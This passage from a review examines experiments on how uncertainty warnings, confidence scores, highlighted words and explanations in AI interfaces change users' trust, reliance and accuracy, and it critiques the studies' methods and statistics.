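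One possible reason for the disagreement is that knowing a cause of error can make people either more careful or more forgiving. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need to compare how much people rely on the AI when the condition stated in the warning holds and when it doesn't.

### Verbal uncertainty

Language models can put a warning in the answer itself by opening with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Users can hardly miss it there, but they may overlook a line at the bottom of the screen.

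Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured trust, reliance and accuracy in the same experiment. They asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer from memory. Three groups saw answers from a fictional search engine called AI system A. The answers were taken from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong. One group saw no hedges. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems like...") and in an impersonal form for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). A fourth group saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the internet.

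| Group | Final answer agreed with the AI's | Final answer correct | Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | Willingness to use it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No hedges** | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.90 | 3.25 |
| **First-person hedges** | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.86 | 2.91 |
| **Impersonal hedges** | 77.6% | 67.9% | 4.00 | 3.36 |
| **No AI answers** | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. Even with first-person hedges, people did no better than those who had no AI answers, which is unsurprising because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

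Only one of the two trust measures changed. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system, but their beliefs about its trustworthiness, including its ability, benevolence and integrity, did not change. This gives no support to the argument that admitting doubt makes a system seem more honest. It doesn't fit the bad-news argument well either, since on that view belief in the system's ability should have fallen. Kim and colleagues report, though, that people had less confidence in the system's individual answers when they saw first-person hedges. Perhaps people thought the system was decent but too hesitant to be useful, as one participant called it "very non-committal".

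The wording also affected what people said when asked why the system was sometimes uncertain. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7% pointed to limitations of the AI itself, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed hard questions or conflicting sources. This may explain why only first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" made people less willing to use the system. A few participants thought the hedges were a way of avoiding liability, which is a reason to ignore the hedges.

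The hedges in this experiment contained no information about which answers were wrong, because the researchers had assigned them at random. They helped because errors were so common. An exploratory analysis makes this clear. Among people who saw first-person hedges, a hedge lowered the share of correct final answers from 92.2% to 89.2% where the system was right, and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% where the system was wrong. With as many wrong answers as right ones, this is an average gain of 2.7 percentage points. But suppose that people reacted in the same way to hedges from a system that is right 80% of the time:

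(0.8 × −3.0) + (0.2 × 8.4) ≈ −0.7

The gain has become a small loss. For the impersonal hedges, which made people miss more of the system's right answers, the same calculation gives a loss of about 6.3 points. These numbers are only an illustration, since people might treat a better system differently. Still, hedging at random seems a poor idea for an accurate system, for the same reason that overruling at random was in the invented example.

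A hedge that appeared mainly with wrong answers should work better. Kim and colleagues note that when they ran their study in 2023, language models already produced phrases of doubt and confidence, but these phrases matched the models' accuracy poorly.

### Scores and highlights

A score or highlight can show more precisely where the doubt lies, either by giving one number for a whole answer or by marking individual steps or words. Its usefulness depends on its source.

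Warnings are often based on the probability that a language model assigns to each word as it writes. For another group in their experiment, Bo and colleagues coloured a word red if its probability was below about 37%, and pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. Readers learned that red meant "uncertain" and pink meant "slightly uncertain". However, a low probability often means only that there were several ways of saying the same thing. If a model is equally likely to write "probably" or "likely", whichever it writes turns pink, even though the facts are not in doubt. A false statement can also go unmarked because the model gave every word a high probability.

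On the logic questions, people who saw the highlights switched to wrong advice 38% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw no warning (p = .01). They also switched to right advice less often (52% versus 66%), but this difference was not significant. On the jars, significantly fewer of them fully adopted a good estimate. They also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. The highlights apparently made people doubt the advice as a whole, as a blanket disclaimer might, and reading took longer with them.

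Villavicencio and colleagues found something close to the opposite. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, along with GPT-4o-mini's answers and reasoning. Again, half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score. A third saw words shaded in red according to their probability, and could hover over a word for the exact value or hide the shading below a chosen level. A fourth saw no uncertainty information.

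Word-level shading made people agree with the model more. The single score and the diagram did not increase agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also searched the internet less often and checked fewer of the links provided. They seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

Shaded words lowered reliance in Bo and colleagues' study, where participants had already committed to an answer before they saw any advice, so the red words gave them a reason to keep it. Shading raised reliance in the later study, where participants had no answer of their own to fall back on. They may have taken the unshaded words as confirmed, and a mostly unshaded answer as safe. That would be a serious mistake, because the researchers deliberately did not select these scores for quality. Villavicencio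 and colleagues point out that such estimates often remain overconfident when the answer is wrong. When a case-level warning fails to appear beside a wrong answer, users have a reason not to check it, which can do more harm than giving no warnings at all.

People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about designs that showed how confident the chatbot was. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't have to.

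Warren and colleagues then measured trust and perceived accuracy, but not reliance, in an experiment with 5,151 people. They varied the topic (gardening, mathematics or medicine), whether the chatbot's response was correct, and whether it came with an indicator of confidence (a label, a percentage or a phrase), information about sources, or neither. Both kinds of indicator had a small effect on people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the response was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

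The effect's disappearance is hard to reconcile with the argument that a warning protects trust by excusing errors in advance. The interviewees expected a label to matter after an error. One said that with a low-confidence error "at least I understood", and another said he would probably stop using AI after a high-confidence one. People may overestimate how much a label will matter to them once they know the truth. Excuses may also matter more over weeks of use, when people have many errors to make sense of.

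Some case-level displays have raised trust. Warren and colleagues describe work by Do and colleagues, who highlighted parts of a model's answers according to how factual they were. Readers found the answers easier to check and trusted the system more than when they saw plain text. Kim and colleagues mention a similar result from Radensky and colleagues, who studied a chatbot that recommended music. Accurate signals of confidence increased trust the most, without encouraging over-reliance. Both displays could mark outputs as good or as doubtful, so the rise in trust may have come from the reassurance rather than the warnings. A designer who added only warnings might not see the same rise.

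### Several answers side by side

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A chat window normally shows only one answer. Showing several at once lets users see the disagreement without having to interpret a score.

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tested whether seeing several of a model's answers to the same question changes people's trust. The participants were 19 people at their university, nearly all of them graduate students. Each person considered one question, such as who invented the lightbulb, and filled in a trust questionnaire after seeing each of three displays, which were one answer by GPT-4, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages in matching colours. Trust scores did not differ significantly between the displays. With only 19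 people spread over four questions, the study was likely to detect only a very large effect, so this is weak evidence that the displays make no difference. The researchers did not measure reliance or accuracy.

The interviews suggest that trust moved in both directions. One participant who saw conflicting answers concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, whose ten answers agreed on the main point, said she wouldn't even check Google after getting the same answer every time. Average trust can stay the same if agreement raises some people's trust while disagreement lowers other people's. One participant took variety as a sign of knowledge because more answers contained more facts.

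Agreement is good evidence only if the model's errors vary from one answer to the next. Swoopes and colleagues say that a wrong answer could come up more often than the right one, and this happened with one of their own questions. In a logic puzzle, Keira is the oldest child in her family, Clarissa is the youngest in hers, and both have brothers. The question is which has an elder brother. It must be Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers on the screen named Keira first, and some of those went on to contradict themselves. A participant who read the explanations closely could have noticed something was wrong, but one who went with the majority would have been more confident in the false answer than someone who saw it only once.

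## Whether explanations raise trust, and why the findings conflict

Many of the people who saw a warning in these experiments also saw an explanation, which may have changed their trust on its own.

Research on explainable AI has often assumed that explanations raise trust. Kästner and colleagues called this the explainability-trust hypothesis in 2021. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) quote it in *Explaining the Unexplainable* as "Explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder." A stakeholder can be anyone with an interest in the system, including its users.

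For the heat map of the skin classifier, the argument behind the hypothesis has three premises:

1. The viewer understands the heat map.
2. The heat map gives the viewer grounds for confidence, for instance by showing that the score depends on the mole and not on the skin around it.
3. The viewer trusts the classifier more because of those grounds.

The first premise fails when people don't read an explanation or can't follow it. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews by Naiseh and colleagues with physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs. Some skipped the explanations because they weren't interested, because reading them delayed the decision, or because the explanations seemed redundant or too complex. Others misunderstood them or looked at them only to confirm what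 they already thought.

The third premise fails when trust rests on something else. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, describe a project in Vienna in which local people helped create a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The participants appreciated the detailed account of the calculation, but it had little influence on them. They trusted the tool mainly because researchers had made it rather than a for-profit company.

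The standard objection to the second premise is that an explanation can also reveal a fault. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, a method for computing which parts of an input influenced an output. One of their examples was a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow in the background. Sadeghi and colleagues recount that people trusted it less once an explanation showed them this. Their lower trust was justified, since such a classifier would probably miss a wolf on grass. According to Visser and colleagues, Kästner's group itself suggested that explanations might reveal problems people would otherwise have missed, and that this might be one reason for the mixed results.

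A calculation makes the objection more precise. Take again the invented user who sees an 80% chance that the skin classifier is a good one (right 95% of the time) and a 20% chance that it is a poor one (right 70% of the time), and who therefore expects 90% accuracy. Suppose the heat map falls on the mole in 90% of photographs if the classifier is good, and in only 40% if it is poor. The chance of seeing a heat map on the mole is then

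(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.80

By Bayes' rule, such a heat map raises the probability that the classifier is good to 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90, and the accuracy the user expects to 92.5%. A heat map that falls elsewhere lowers the probability to 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.40 and the expected accuracy to 80%. The average over both outcomes is

(0.8 × 92.5) + (0.2 × 80) = 90%

If users start with accurate beliefs about AI systems and update correctly on the evidence, informative explanations should raise the accuracy they expect from some systems and lower it for others, without changing the average. If explanations raise expected accuracy for almost every system, then either people had too low an opinion of AI to begin with, or the explanations persuade them regardless of their content.

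However, trust can rise even if expected accuracy doesn't. Someone who can check each heat map may be more willing to use the classifier because they expect to notice when it goes wrong. Several experiments have tested whether people actually do notice.

### What the reviews found

Atf and Lewis searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both explainability and trust. They kept 90 of the 1,305 papers and combined the results in a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the true correlation to differ between studies. The average correlation between explainability and trust was r = 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218).

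A correlation of 0.196 means that explainability accounts for under 4% of the variation in trust, but that percentage makes the relationship sound weaker than it is. If every study had compared two equal groups, one with an explanation and one without, the same correlation would correspond to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who got an explanation would then trust the system more than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

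The studies' results also vary widely. An estimated 78% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance (I² = 78%). The variance of the true correlations (τ²) was 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie between 0.01 and 0.38, so explanations would barely affect trust in some settings, raise it considerably in others, and hardly ever lower it. If people regularly used explanations to discover faults, we would expect explanations to lower trust more often.

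But the average may not measure the effect of explanations, because a correlation can come from a survey that asks the same people how explainable a system seems and how much they trust it. Liu and colleagues, whose study Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, ran such a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it. Physicians who liked the system for other reasons might have rated it highly on both questions. If many of the 90 studies are like this one, the correlation of 0.196 is little evidence of what would happen if a designer added an explanation.

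Atf and Lewis report that they excluded qualitative studies without statistical indicators, yet 30 of their 90 studies measured trust by qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. It is hard to see how these methods would produce a correlation. They also give the main result as 0.194 in some places, with a slightly different interval, and call it "moderate" in the abstract but "weak" in the analysis. These problems don't change the broad picture, but the confidence interval is probably narrower than the data justify. They also focused mainly on AI that does not generate text or images, so the average may not apply to chatbots.

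Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed only studies of practising clinicians. They searched for papers in March 2023, screened 778 and kept ten. Explanations increased trust in five of these studies. In two, they could increase or decrease it, depending for example on their form. Two others found no effect, and one reached no conclusion, though the review's abstract counts it as finding no effect. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be moderate or moderate to high in all ten.

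Such a count gives a study of ten physicians the same weight as one of 295, and it treats very different questions as equivalent. Evans and colleagues, one of the five teams that found an increase, surveyed pathologists about explanations that highlighted parts of an image. About 70% agreed that the explanations had increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed. To answer, they had to guess how much they would have trusted the system without the explanations. Gaube and colleagues instead showed 223 physicians chest and other X-rays with and without marks explaining the AI's advice, and found little or no effect on trust.

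Researchers can't tell from the average or the count whether trust rose for good systems and fell for bad ones. To find out, they have to vary the quality of the system and the explanation separately.

### When people can see how well the system performs

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) reports an early experiment of this kind. The 286 participants imagined managing a company's social media pages. They marked 15 tweets as offensive or not, first alone and then with a classifier's prediction in view. The three classifiers were right about 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. The researchers made the worst by training a copy of the best on reversed labels.

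Each participant saw one classifier, with one of three displays. The first showed only the verdict. The second also highlighted the four words that influenced it most, and the third instead highlighted four random words. To check that the influential words were a faithful explanation, the researchers fed the classifiers those four words alone. The verdict was the same as for the full tweet at least 97% of the time.

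Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire with 19 items about trust. These are the average scores, from 1 to 5:

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **97%** | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| **76%** | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| **3%** | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust most. People trusted every version of a better classifier more than every version of a worse one, and no explanation raised trust in any of the three classifiers. With the 76% classifier, highlighting random words lowered trust, but highlighting influential words did not. This is desirable, because random highlights are a poor explanation. With the worst classifier, neither kind of highlight made much difference, so the explanations did not mislead people into trusting it.

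The result for the best classifier is harder to reconcile with either the hypothesis or the objection. Its faithful explanations revealed no fault in its verdicts, but they still lowered trust. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a classifier to reason as they do. The words that best predict the label may not be the ones that make a tweet offensive to a human reader, so the highlights look wrong even when the verdict is right. An explanation can therefore lower trust in a trustworthy system by seeming to reveal a fault that isn't there.

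People's behavior with the best classifier suggested the opposite. When it was wrong, people shown influential words changed a correct label to match it in 36% of cases, compared with 17% for people shown random words and 6% for those shown no explanation. The apparent effect on over-reliance is large, but each group had only about 30 people, and the classifier made so few errors that each participant had only about one chance to follow it into a mistake. The researchers call this measure ambiguous and say it needs validation.

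People could judge these classifiers for themselves because they could tell whether a tweet was offensive. In other tasks, people find out how good the system is only if someone later tells them the right answer. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared such feedback with explanations in two experiments with 800 and 711 participants. People read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They revised their estimates after seeing the prediction of an AI that was right about 79% of the time.

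Some participants also saw a bar chart of the features that mattered most to the AI, either for all couples or for the couple in question. Some learned after each revised estimate what the couple had actually done. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI's prediction, which they call the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's prediction)

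Someone who first estimates 40%, sees the AI predict 80% and settles on 60% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice measures reliance, though Ahn and colleagues treat it as a measure of "behavioral trust".

Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. The two kinds of bar chart raised it by 0.09 to 0.15, and only one of the four estimates was statistically significant (p = .038). The researchers conclude that explanations did not robustly improve trust. However, all four estimates are positive, and pooling the two experiments gives an increase of about 0.13 for each kind of chart, with intervals that just exclude zero. The result depended on how the researchers treated cases in which the person and the AI already nearly agreed. Explanations most likely raised reliance slightly, by less than half as much as feedback.

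Feedback made people rely more on the AI, which was appropriate because the AI was better than most people at the task. It did not make people much better at deciding when to follow the AI. The share of estimates that went past the AI's prediction rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. People often went against the AI after following it had led to a poor result. Feedback significantly improved accuracy in the first experiment but not in the second. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in either experiment.

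### Explanations that persuade without informing

People who can't judge an answer and never learn whether it was right have little to rely on except the explanation. Sadeghi and colleagues tested this situation by introducing 162 people to SAL3, supposedly a machine-learning system that helped label data. SAL3 actually picked its answers at random, and the researchers selected cases so that exactly half of the answers were right.

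Each person judged eight cases from two of three topics: a patient's risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day at a place in Australia, and whether water from a particular source was safe to drink. They gave an answer, saw SAL3's prediction and could then change their answer. One group also saw a written explanation. For a 28-year-old woman with a low predicted risk of a stroke, the explanation was that 86.36% of people with similar values for the most influential features were also at low risk. Other explanations were counterfactuals, which listed the values that would have had to change for the prediction to be different.

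The figures in the explanations came from real records. The explanations were still misleading, because they left out how many similar cases there were and because SAL3 had not used the records. With enough features to choose from, a program can usually find some group of similar cases that supports whichever answer it has picked.

When people's first answer differed from SAL3's, the odds that they switched were 2.18 times as high with an explanation as without one (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). People who were unsure of their first answer switched most. For those with no confidence in it, the modelled chance of switching was 87% with an explanation and 71% without. For those who were confident, it was 14% and 10%. Reported trust was also higher with an explanation. The odds of a higher rating were 2.68 times as high for "I trust the system" and 1.98 times as high for trusting it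 to do the rest of the labelling alone.

This is clear evidence that an explanation can raise trust in a system that doesn't deserve it, although the interval for switching is wide and barely excludes no effect. The comparison group saw no explanation, so the result isn't evidence that misleading explanations persuade people more than faithful ones. A faithful explanation of SAL3's predictions would have been that it was guessing, which is also a warning that it is unreliable.

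One possible cause is that people respond more to the presence of a reason than to its content. Papenmeier and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people complied with a request more often if it came with a reason, even an empty one. The quality of the reason did matter when complying had greater consequences. People who label water samples for a survey have nothing at stake, so they may have given SAL3's reasons less thought than they would have before drinking the water.

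SAL3's users had no practical way to find the flaw in its explanations. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, published in 2026 with data from 2022) gave people a better chance of finding a flaw. In an online study in German, 218 participants rated how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk, from 0% to 100%. They saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's suitability rating. For three applicants, the algorithm's rating was accurate, matching the judgement of six graduate students in organisational psychology. For the other three, it was 40% too low.

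Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as English skills and final grade, had affected the rating. When the rating was too low, the bars were too low as well. In one example, the chart showed the applicant's final grade as a strong negative and their English as a weakness, but the CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English. The researchers expected people to notice the contradiction and trust the rating less. Because the evidence of the error was on the screen, the experiment directly tested the objection that a good explanation exposes errors.

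People found the inaccurate ratings less expected than the accurate ones, trusted the algorithm less and moved further from its figures. The researchers had predicted that the bar charts would strengthen this reaction, but they didn't. The charts made people feel they understood the algorithm better (3.04 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.58 without a chart), had almost no effect on reported trust, and led people to stay closer to the inaccurate ratings. For accurate ratings, the charts made little difference to what people did.

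This last result needs replication because it came from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers ran after the effect they had predicted failed to appear. Hunsicker and colleagues also report the interaction between explanation and accuracy as F(1, 216) = 7.40, p < .001, but that F corresponds to p ≈ .007. The result would still be significant, and it agrees with earlier findings. Naiseh and colleagues, for example, studied 41 medical practitioners who prescribed chemotherapy with the help of an AI. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

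Hunsicker and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the charts' effect. People may take the existence of an explanation as a sign that the system is transparent and so deserves trust, which is close to the honesty argument for warnings. Or feeling that they understand the rating may be enough to make people follow it, even if they haven't checked anything. The second reason fits the data better, because the feeling of understanding rose and ratings of the algorithm's competence did not. But the researchers didn't ask participants whether the algorithm seemed transparent, so they couldn't test the first.

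### Explanations in conversation

A chatbot can answer each user's own questions, which a fixed bar chart may not cover. This should help people understand the explanation, which is the first premise of the hypothesis. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people, who decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then again with an AI's advice.

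One group got no explanations. A second group could open five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, including a chart of the most important features and the smallest change to the applicant's profile that would reverse the prediction. Two groups got the same five kinds through a scripted chatbot. For one of these groups, the chatbot also compared the AI's reasons with the three features the user had named as most important. The last group could type any question to a GPT-4 chatbot that drew on the same five kinds of explanation.

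He and colleagues report that the conversational interface led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, though they describe the improvements as limited. The conversational interface did not make people's reliance more appropriate. Users of both the dashboard and the chatbots over-relied on the AI, and the version with GPT-4 made this worse. That version was not in the researchers' registered plan, so the finding about it is more tentative than the rest.

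The averages for all participants show how little people distinguished good advice from bad. Their final decisions agreed with the AI 84.7% of the time and were correct 64.5% of the time, while the AI was right 70% of the time. Each decision had only two options, so these figures determine how often people agreed with right and wrong advice. Suppose that the AI was right about seven of the ten applicants, and that the average person agreed with it on *a* of those seven and on *b* of the other three. Then

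*a* + *b* = 8.47

*a* + (3 − *b*) = 6.45

which gives *a* ≈ 5.96 and *b* ≈ 2.51. People ended up agreeing with about 85% of the right advice and 84% of the wrong advice. They would have done better by always following the AI, as its 70% was higher than their 64.5%. These averages include the group without explanations, so they don't show what the explanations did, but they leave little room for any of the interfaces to have made people much better at spotting errors.

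More time and effort did not help either. People with the dashboard took 34 minutes on average, those with the scripted chatbots 45 to 52 minutes, and those with GPT-4 62 minutes. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. A fluent answer to a person's own question may strengthen this illusion, because it leaves no obvious gap. The bar charts for job applicants may have had the same effect on a smaller scale, since they made people feel they understood more but did not help them find the errors.

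### Which disagreements remain

The results look less contradictory side by side:

| Experiment | AI's accuracy | Explanation | Reported trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Papenmeier and colleagues** | 97% | Influential words | Fell | Rose for wrong outputs (few cases) |
| **Papenmeier and colleagues** | 76% | Influential words | No change | Little change |
| **Ahn and colleagues** | 79% | Charts of features | – | Perhaps a slight rise |
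| **Sadeghi and colleagues** | 50% | Misleading text | Rose | Rose |
| **Hunsicker and colleagues** | Half of the ratings too low | Charts of features | Little change | Rose for wrong outputs |
| **He and colleagues** | 70% | Chatbot instead of dashboard | Rose | Rose, including over-reliance |

Some of the findings conflict because the studies measured different things. Ahn and colleagues found only a weak effect on reliance, whereas most studies in Atf and Lewis's review used questionnaires about trust, so the two results are compatible. Other findings conflict because the studies compared different conditions. He and colleagues report that trust was higher with one way of presenting explanations than with another, which is not evidence that having an explanation is better than having none.

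Explanations probably had opposite effects on reported trust in the experiments with tweets and with SAL3 largely because the tasks differed. Most people can tell whether a tweet is offensive, but few can tell from a list of measurements whether water is safe to drink. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that this difference accounts for much of the conflict in the literature. When people can easily check the answer, they judge the system by its performance, and an explanation either makes no difference or helps them notice an error. If they can't easily check it, they judge the system by its explanation instead.

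Their proposal may also explain why researchers cite the same paper for opposite conclusions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with the help of a model, and showed only some of them how it worked. Ahn and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that seeing how a model works doesn't necessarily make people rely on it more, while Sadeghi and colleagues cite it as evidence that people followed the visible model more closely, even when it was wrong. Sadeghi and colleagues note that the paper contains several experiments, and they class the one with a two-feature model as an easy task, where the explanation had a negligible effect.

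This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Sadeghi and colleagues tested only one combination, a misleading explanation in a task where answers are hard to judge. They sorted the older studies into easy and hard tasks after the results were known. When explanations have no effect in a hard task, Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that people may have been too uncertain to bother with them, or that the researchers used the wrong measure of trust. These exceptions make it hard to say what result would count against the account. A better test would vary how hard the answers are to judge within one experiment, and show some people faithful explanations and others misleading ones.

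The experiment with job applicants doesn't fit the account well. People could check the CVs and noticed that something was wrong with the low ratings, but the charts still drew them closer to those ratings. It therefore remains unclear whether explanations can help people detect errors at all. Ahn and colleagues describe a study by Wang and Yin in which two of four kinds of explanation modestly improved how well trust matched the AI's performance, but only in a task that participants knew something about. Yet Hunsicker and colleagues' results did not change when they accounted for people's experience as recruiters. In the X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, physicians without specialist training in radiology became more accurate with explanations, but radiologists did not. The paper's title indicates that this benefit came from correct advice, so the study shows that explanations can help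 people accept good outputs, but not that they can help people reject bad ones.

Findings also conflict on how much the content of an explanation matters. Random highlights lowered trust in the 76% classifier and influential words did not, so people must have noticed the difference. But charts that contradicted job applicants' CVs did not make people more suspicious. Perhaps this is because the charts took more effort to check. A reader can see at a glance that a highlighted word has nothing to do with whether a tweet is offensive, whereas finding the error in a bar chart means comparing five bars with a CV. Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited by Sadeghi and colleagues, argue that people over-rely on AI when checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task themselves. On this view, a heat map that lights up over an ink mark might put a viewer on guard, while a table of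 numbers with the same information would only make the melanoma score look better supported. To test this, researchers would have to show people the same error in an explanation that is easy to check and in one that is hard to check.

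## Warnings placed inside explanation interfaces

Viewers who have to find the fault in a heat map on their own may well miss it. The designer of the skin-lesion screen could point it out with a line in the panel, such as "Ink on the skin can change this score". To test whether such a line raises trust, a researcher would show one group the panel with the line and another group the panel without it, and keep everything else the same. The researcher would also have to record how often each group followed right and wrong scores, to see whether the line helped.

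A limited search of research preprints found no experiment that added only a warning to an AI's explanations and measured trust, though one may exist. Bo and colleagues came closest by adding a disclaimer to advice that all participants saw with written reasons, but they did not use a trust questionnaire. Most researchers who measured trust changed other things along with the warning.

### A warning about distorted photographs

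Ventura and colleagues tested a warning about the skin-lesion classifier itself. In October 2025 they recruited 418 adults in the UK, selected to resemble the population in sex, age and region, and asked them to assess 15 of the classifier's predictions. Everyone saw the same kind of panel, with a melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score. The researchers varied the introduction that people read beforehand:

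- One group saw no example predictions.
- Another saw two examples in which the classifier was confident.
- Another saw two examples in which it was not confident.
- Another saw one example of each kind.
- The last group saw one example of each kind and a limitation disclosure. It showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change the output, even though the mole is the same.

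The disclosure is a warning about both the score and the explanation, because the heat map can change too. Participants seem to have taken the warning in, since the warned group averaged 3.99 out of 5 on two questions meant to check this, compared with 3.40 for the other groups.

After each prediction, participants rated how much they trusted it and how trustworthy it was. The researchers averaged the two ratings, which were nearly identical. After all 15 predictions, participants filled in a questionnaire with 30 items about their trust in the system. These are the average scores from the researchers' statistical models, converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

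| Introduction | Trust in the system | Trust in individual predictions |
|---|---|---|
| **No examples** | 68.5 | 66.8 |
| **Two confident examples** | 72.1 | 69.8 |
| **Two unconfident examples** | 73.9 | 71.3 |
| **One of each** | 75.8 | 71.2 |
| **One of each and the disclosure** | 75.2 | 73.1 |

The warned group trusted the system more than the group with no examples, by 6.8 points on the questionnaire (p = .020) and 6.3 points on individual predictions. But the warned group had also seen two examples and read what the figures in them implied, so a fairer comparison is with people who saw one example of each kind without the disclosure. The warned group scored 0.6 points lower than these people on the questionnaire (p = .83) and 1.9 points higher on individual predictions (p = .42). The examples therefore probably account for most of the first difference.

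This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the warning, but the estimates are imprecise. Judging by the standard errors, the disclosure could have changed the questionnaire score by anything from a drop of about 6 points to a rise of about 5. For individual predictions, the effect could be anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7. These results rule out a very large effect in either direction, but the effect could still be large enough to matter to a designer.

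The researchers also adjusted the results for differences between the groups, such as their general tendency to trust AI systems. The gap on the questionnaire between the warned group and the group with no examples shrank from 6.8 points to 4.4 and was no longer significant (p = .115). Ventura and colleagues conclude that the groups had differed from the start. Those differences probably explain part of the gap, but about two thirds of it remained after the adjustment, so the loss of significance is not evidence that the introductions had no effect. The gap for individual predictions hardly changed, at 5.7 points, and remained significant.

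The results give little support to the argument that a warning lowers trust because it is bad news. Two unconfident predictions are also a mild warning, yet people who saw them trusted the system no less than people who saw two confident ones. The warned group even estimated the predictions' accuracy 4.7 points higher than people who had seen only confident examples (p = .029).

One possible reason is that the disclosure added little to what participants already knew. Every group had read about the risks of medical AI and the classifier's overall accuracy, and every group saw a reliability score that flagged particular photographs. The disclosure was also hard to apply, so it was not much better than a blanket disclaimer for deciding which predictions to doubt. A viewer can see that a photograph is blurred, but not whether rotating the camera would have changed the score.

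Alternatively, the disclosure may have raised people's opinion of the system's integrity and lowered their opinion of its ability. The questionnaire measures these separately, but Ventura and colleagues report only the total score. They have published their data, so other researchers could check. The data could also show whether people trusted a prediction less when its reliability score was low, as in the case with a melanoma score of 98 and a reliability score of 11. That would test a warning inside the panel, whereas the disclosure came before the panel.

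### The cases people happened to see

The researchers divided the photographs into five packages of 15, with different mixtures of right and wrong predictions, and gave each participant one package. Which package a participant received accounted for 6.4% of the variation in trust in individual predictions, and the introduction accounted for another 5.4%. The package accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in questionnaire scores, and the introduction added 2.4%, which was not a significant improvement.

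The difference looks much larger in the analysis of calibration, where packages explained an average of 30.6% of the variation for individual predictions and introductions added 3.2%. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed how good the predictions in their package were. But much of this difference could have arisen even if nobody had noticed. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between a person's rating and a benchmark, and most of the benchmarks depended on the package. If everyone had rated every prediction 70, people whose package was 90% accurate would have been 20 points off, and people whose package was 65% accurate would have been 5 points off. The package would then have explained all of the variation in calibration, even though the ratings were identical.

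The 6.4% is better evidence that the cases mattered, since it comes from the ratings. However, participants never learned which predictions were right, so they must have responded to what they saw on screen, such as a heat map that missed the mole. Their trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, or 3 points over the whole task, and the researchers found no evidence that calibration improved. This is unsurprising, because people can hardly learn how accurate a classifier is without being told which predictions are right.

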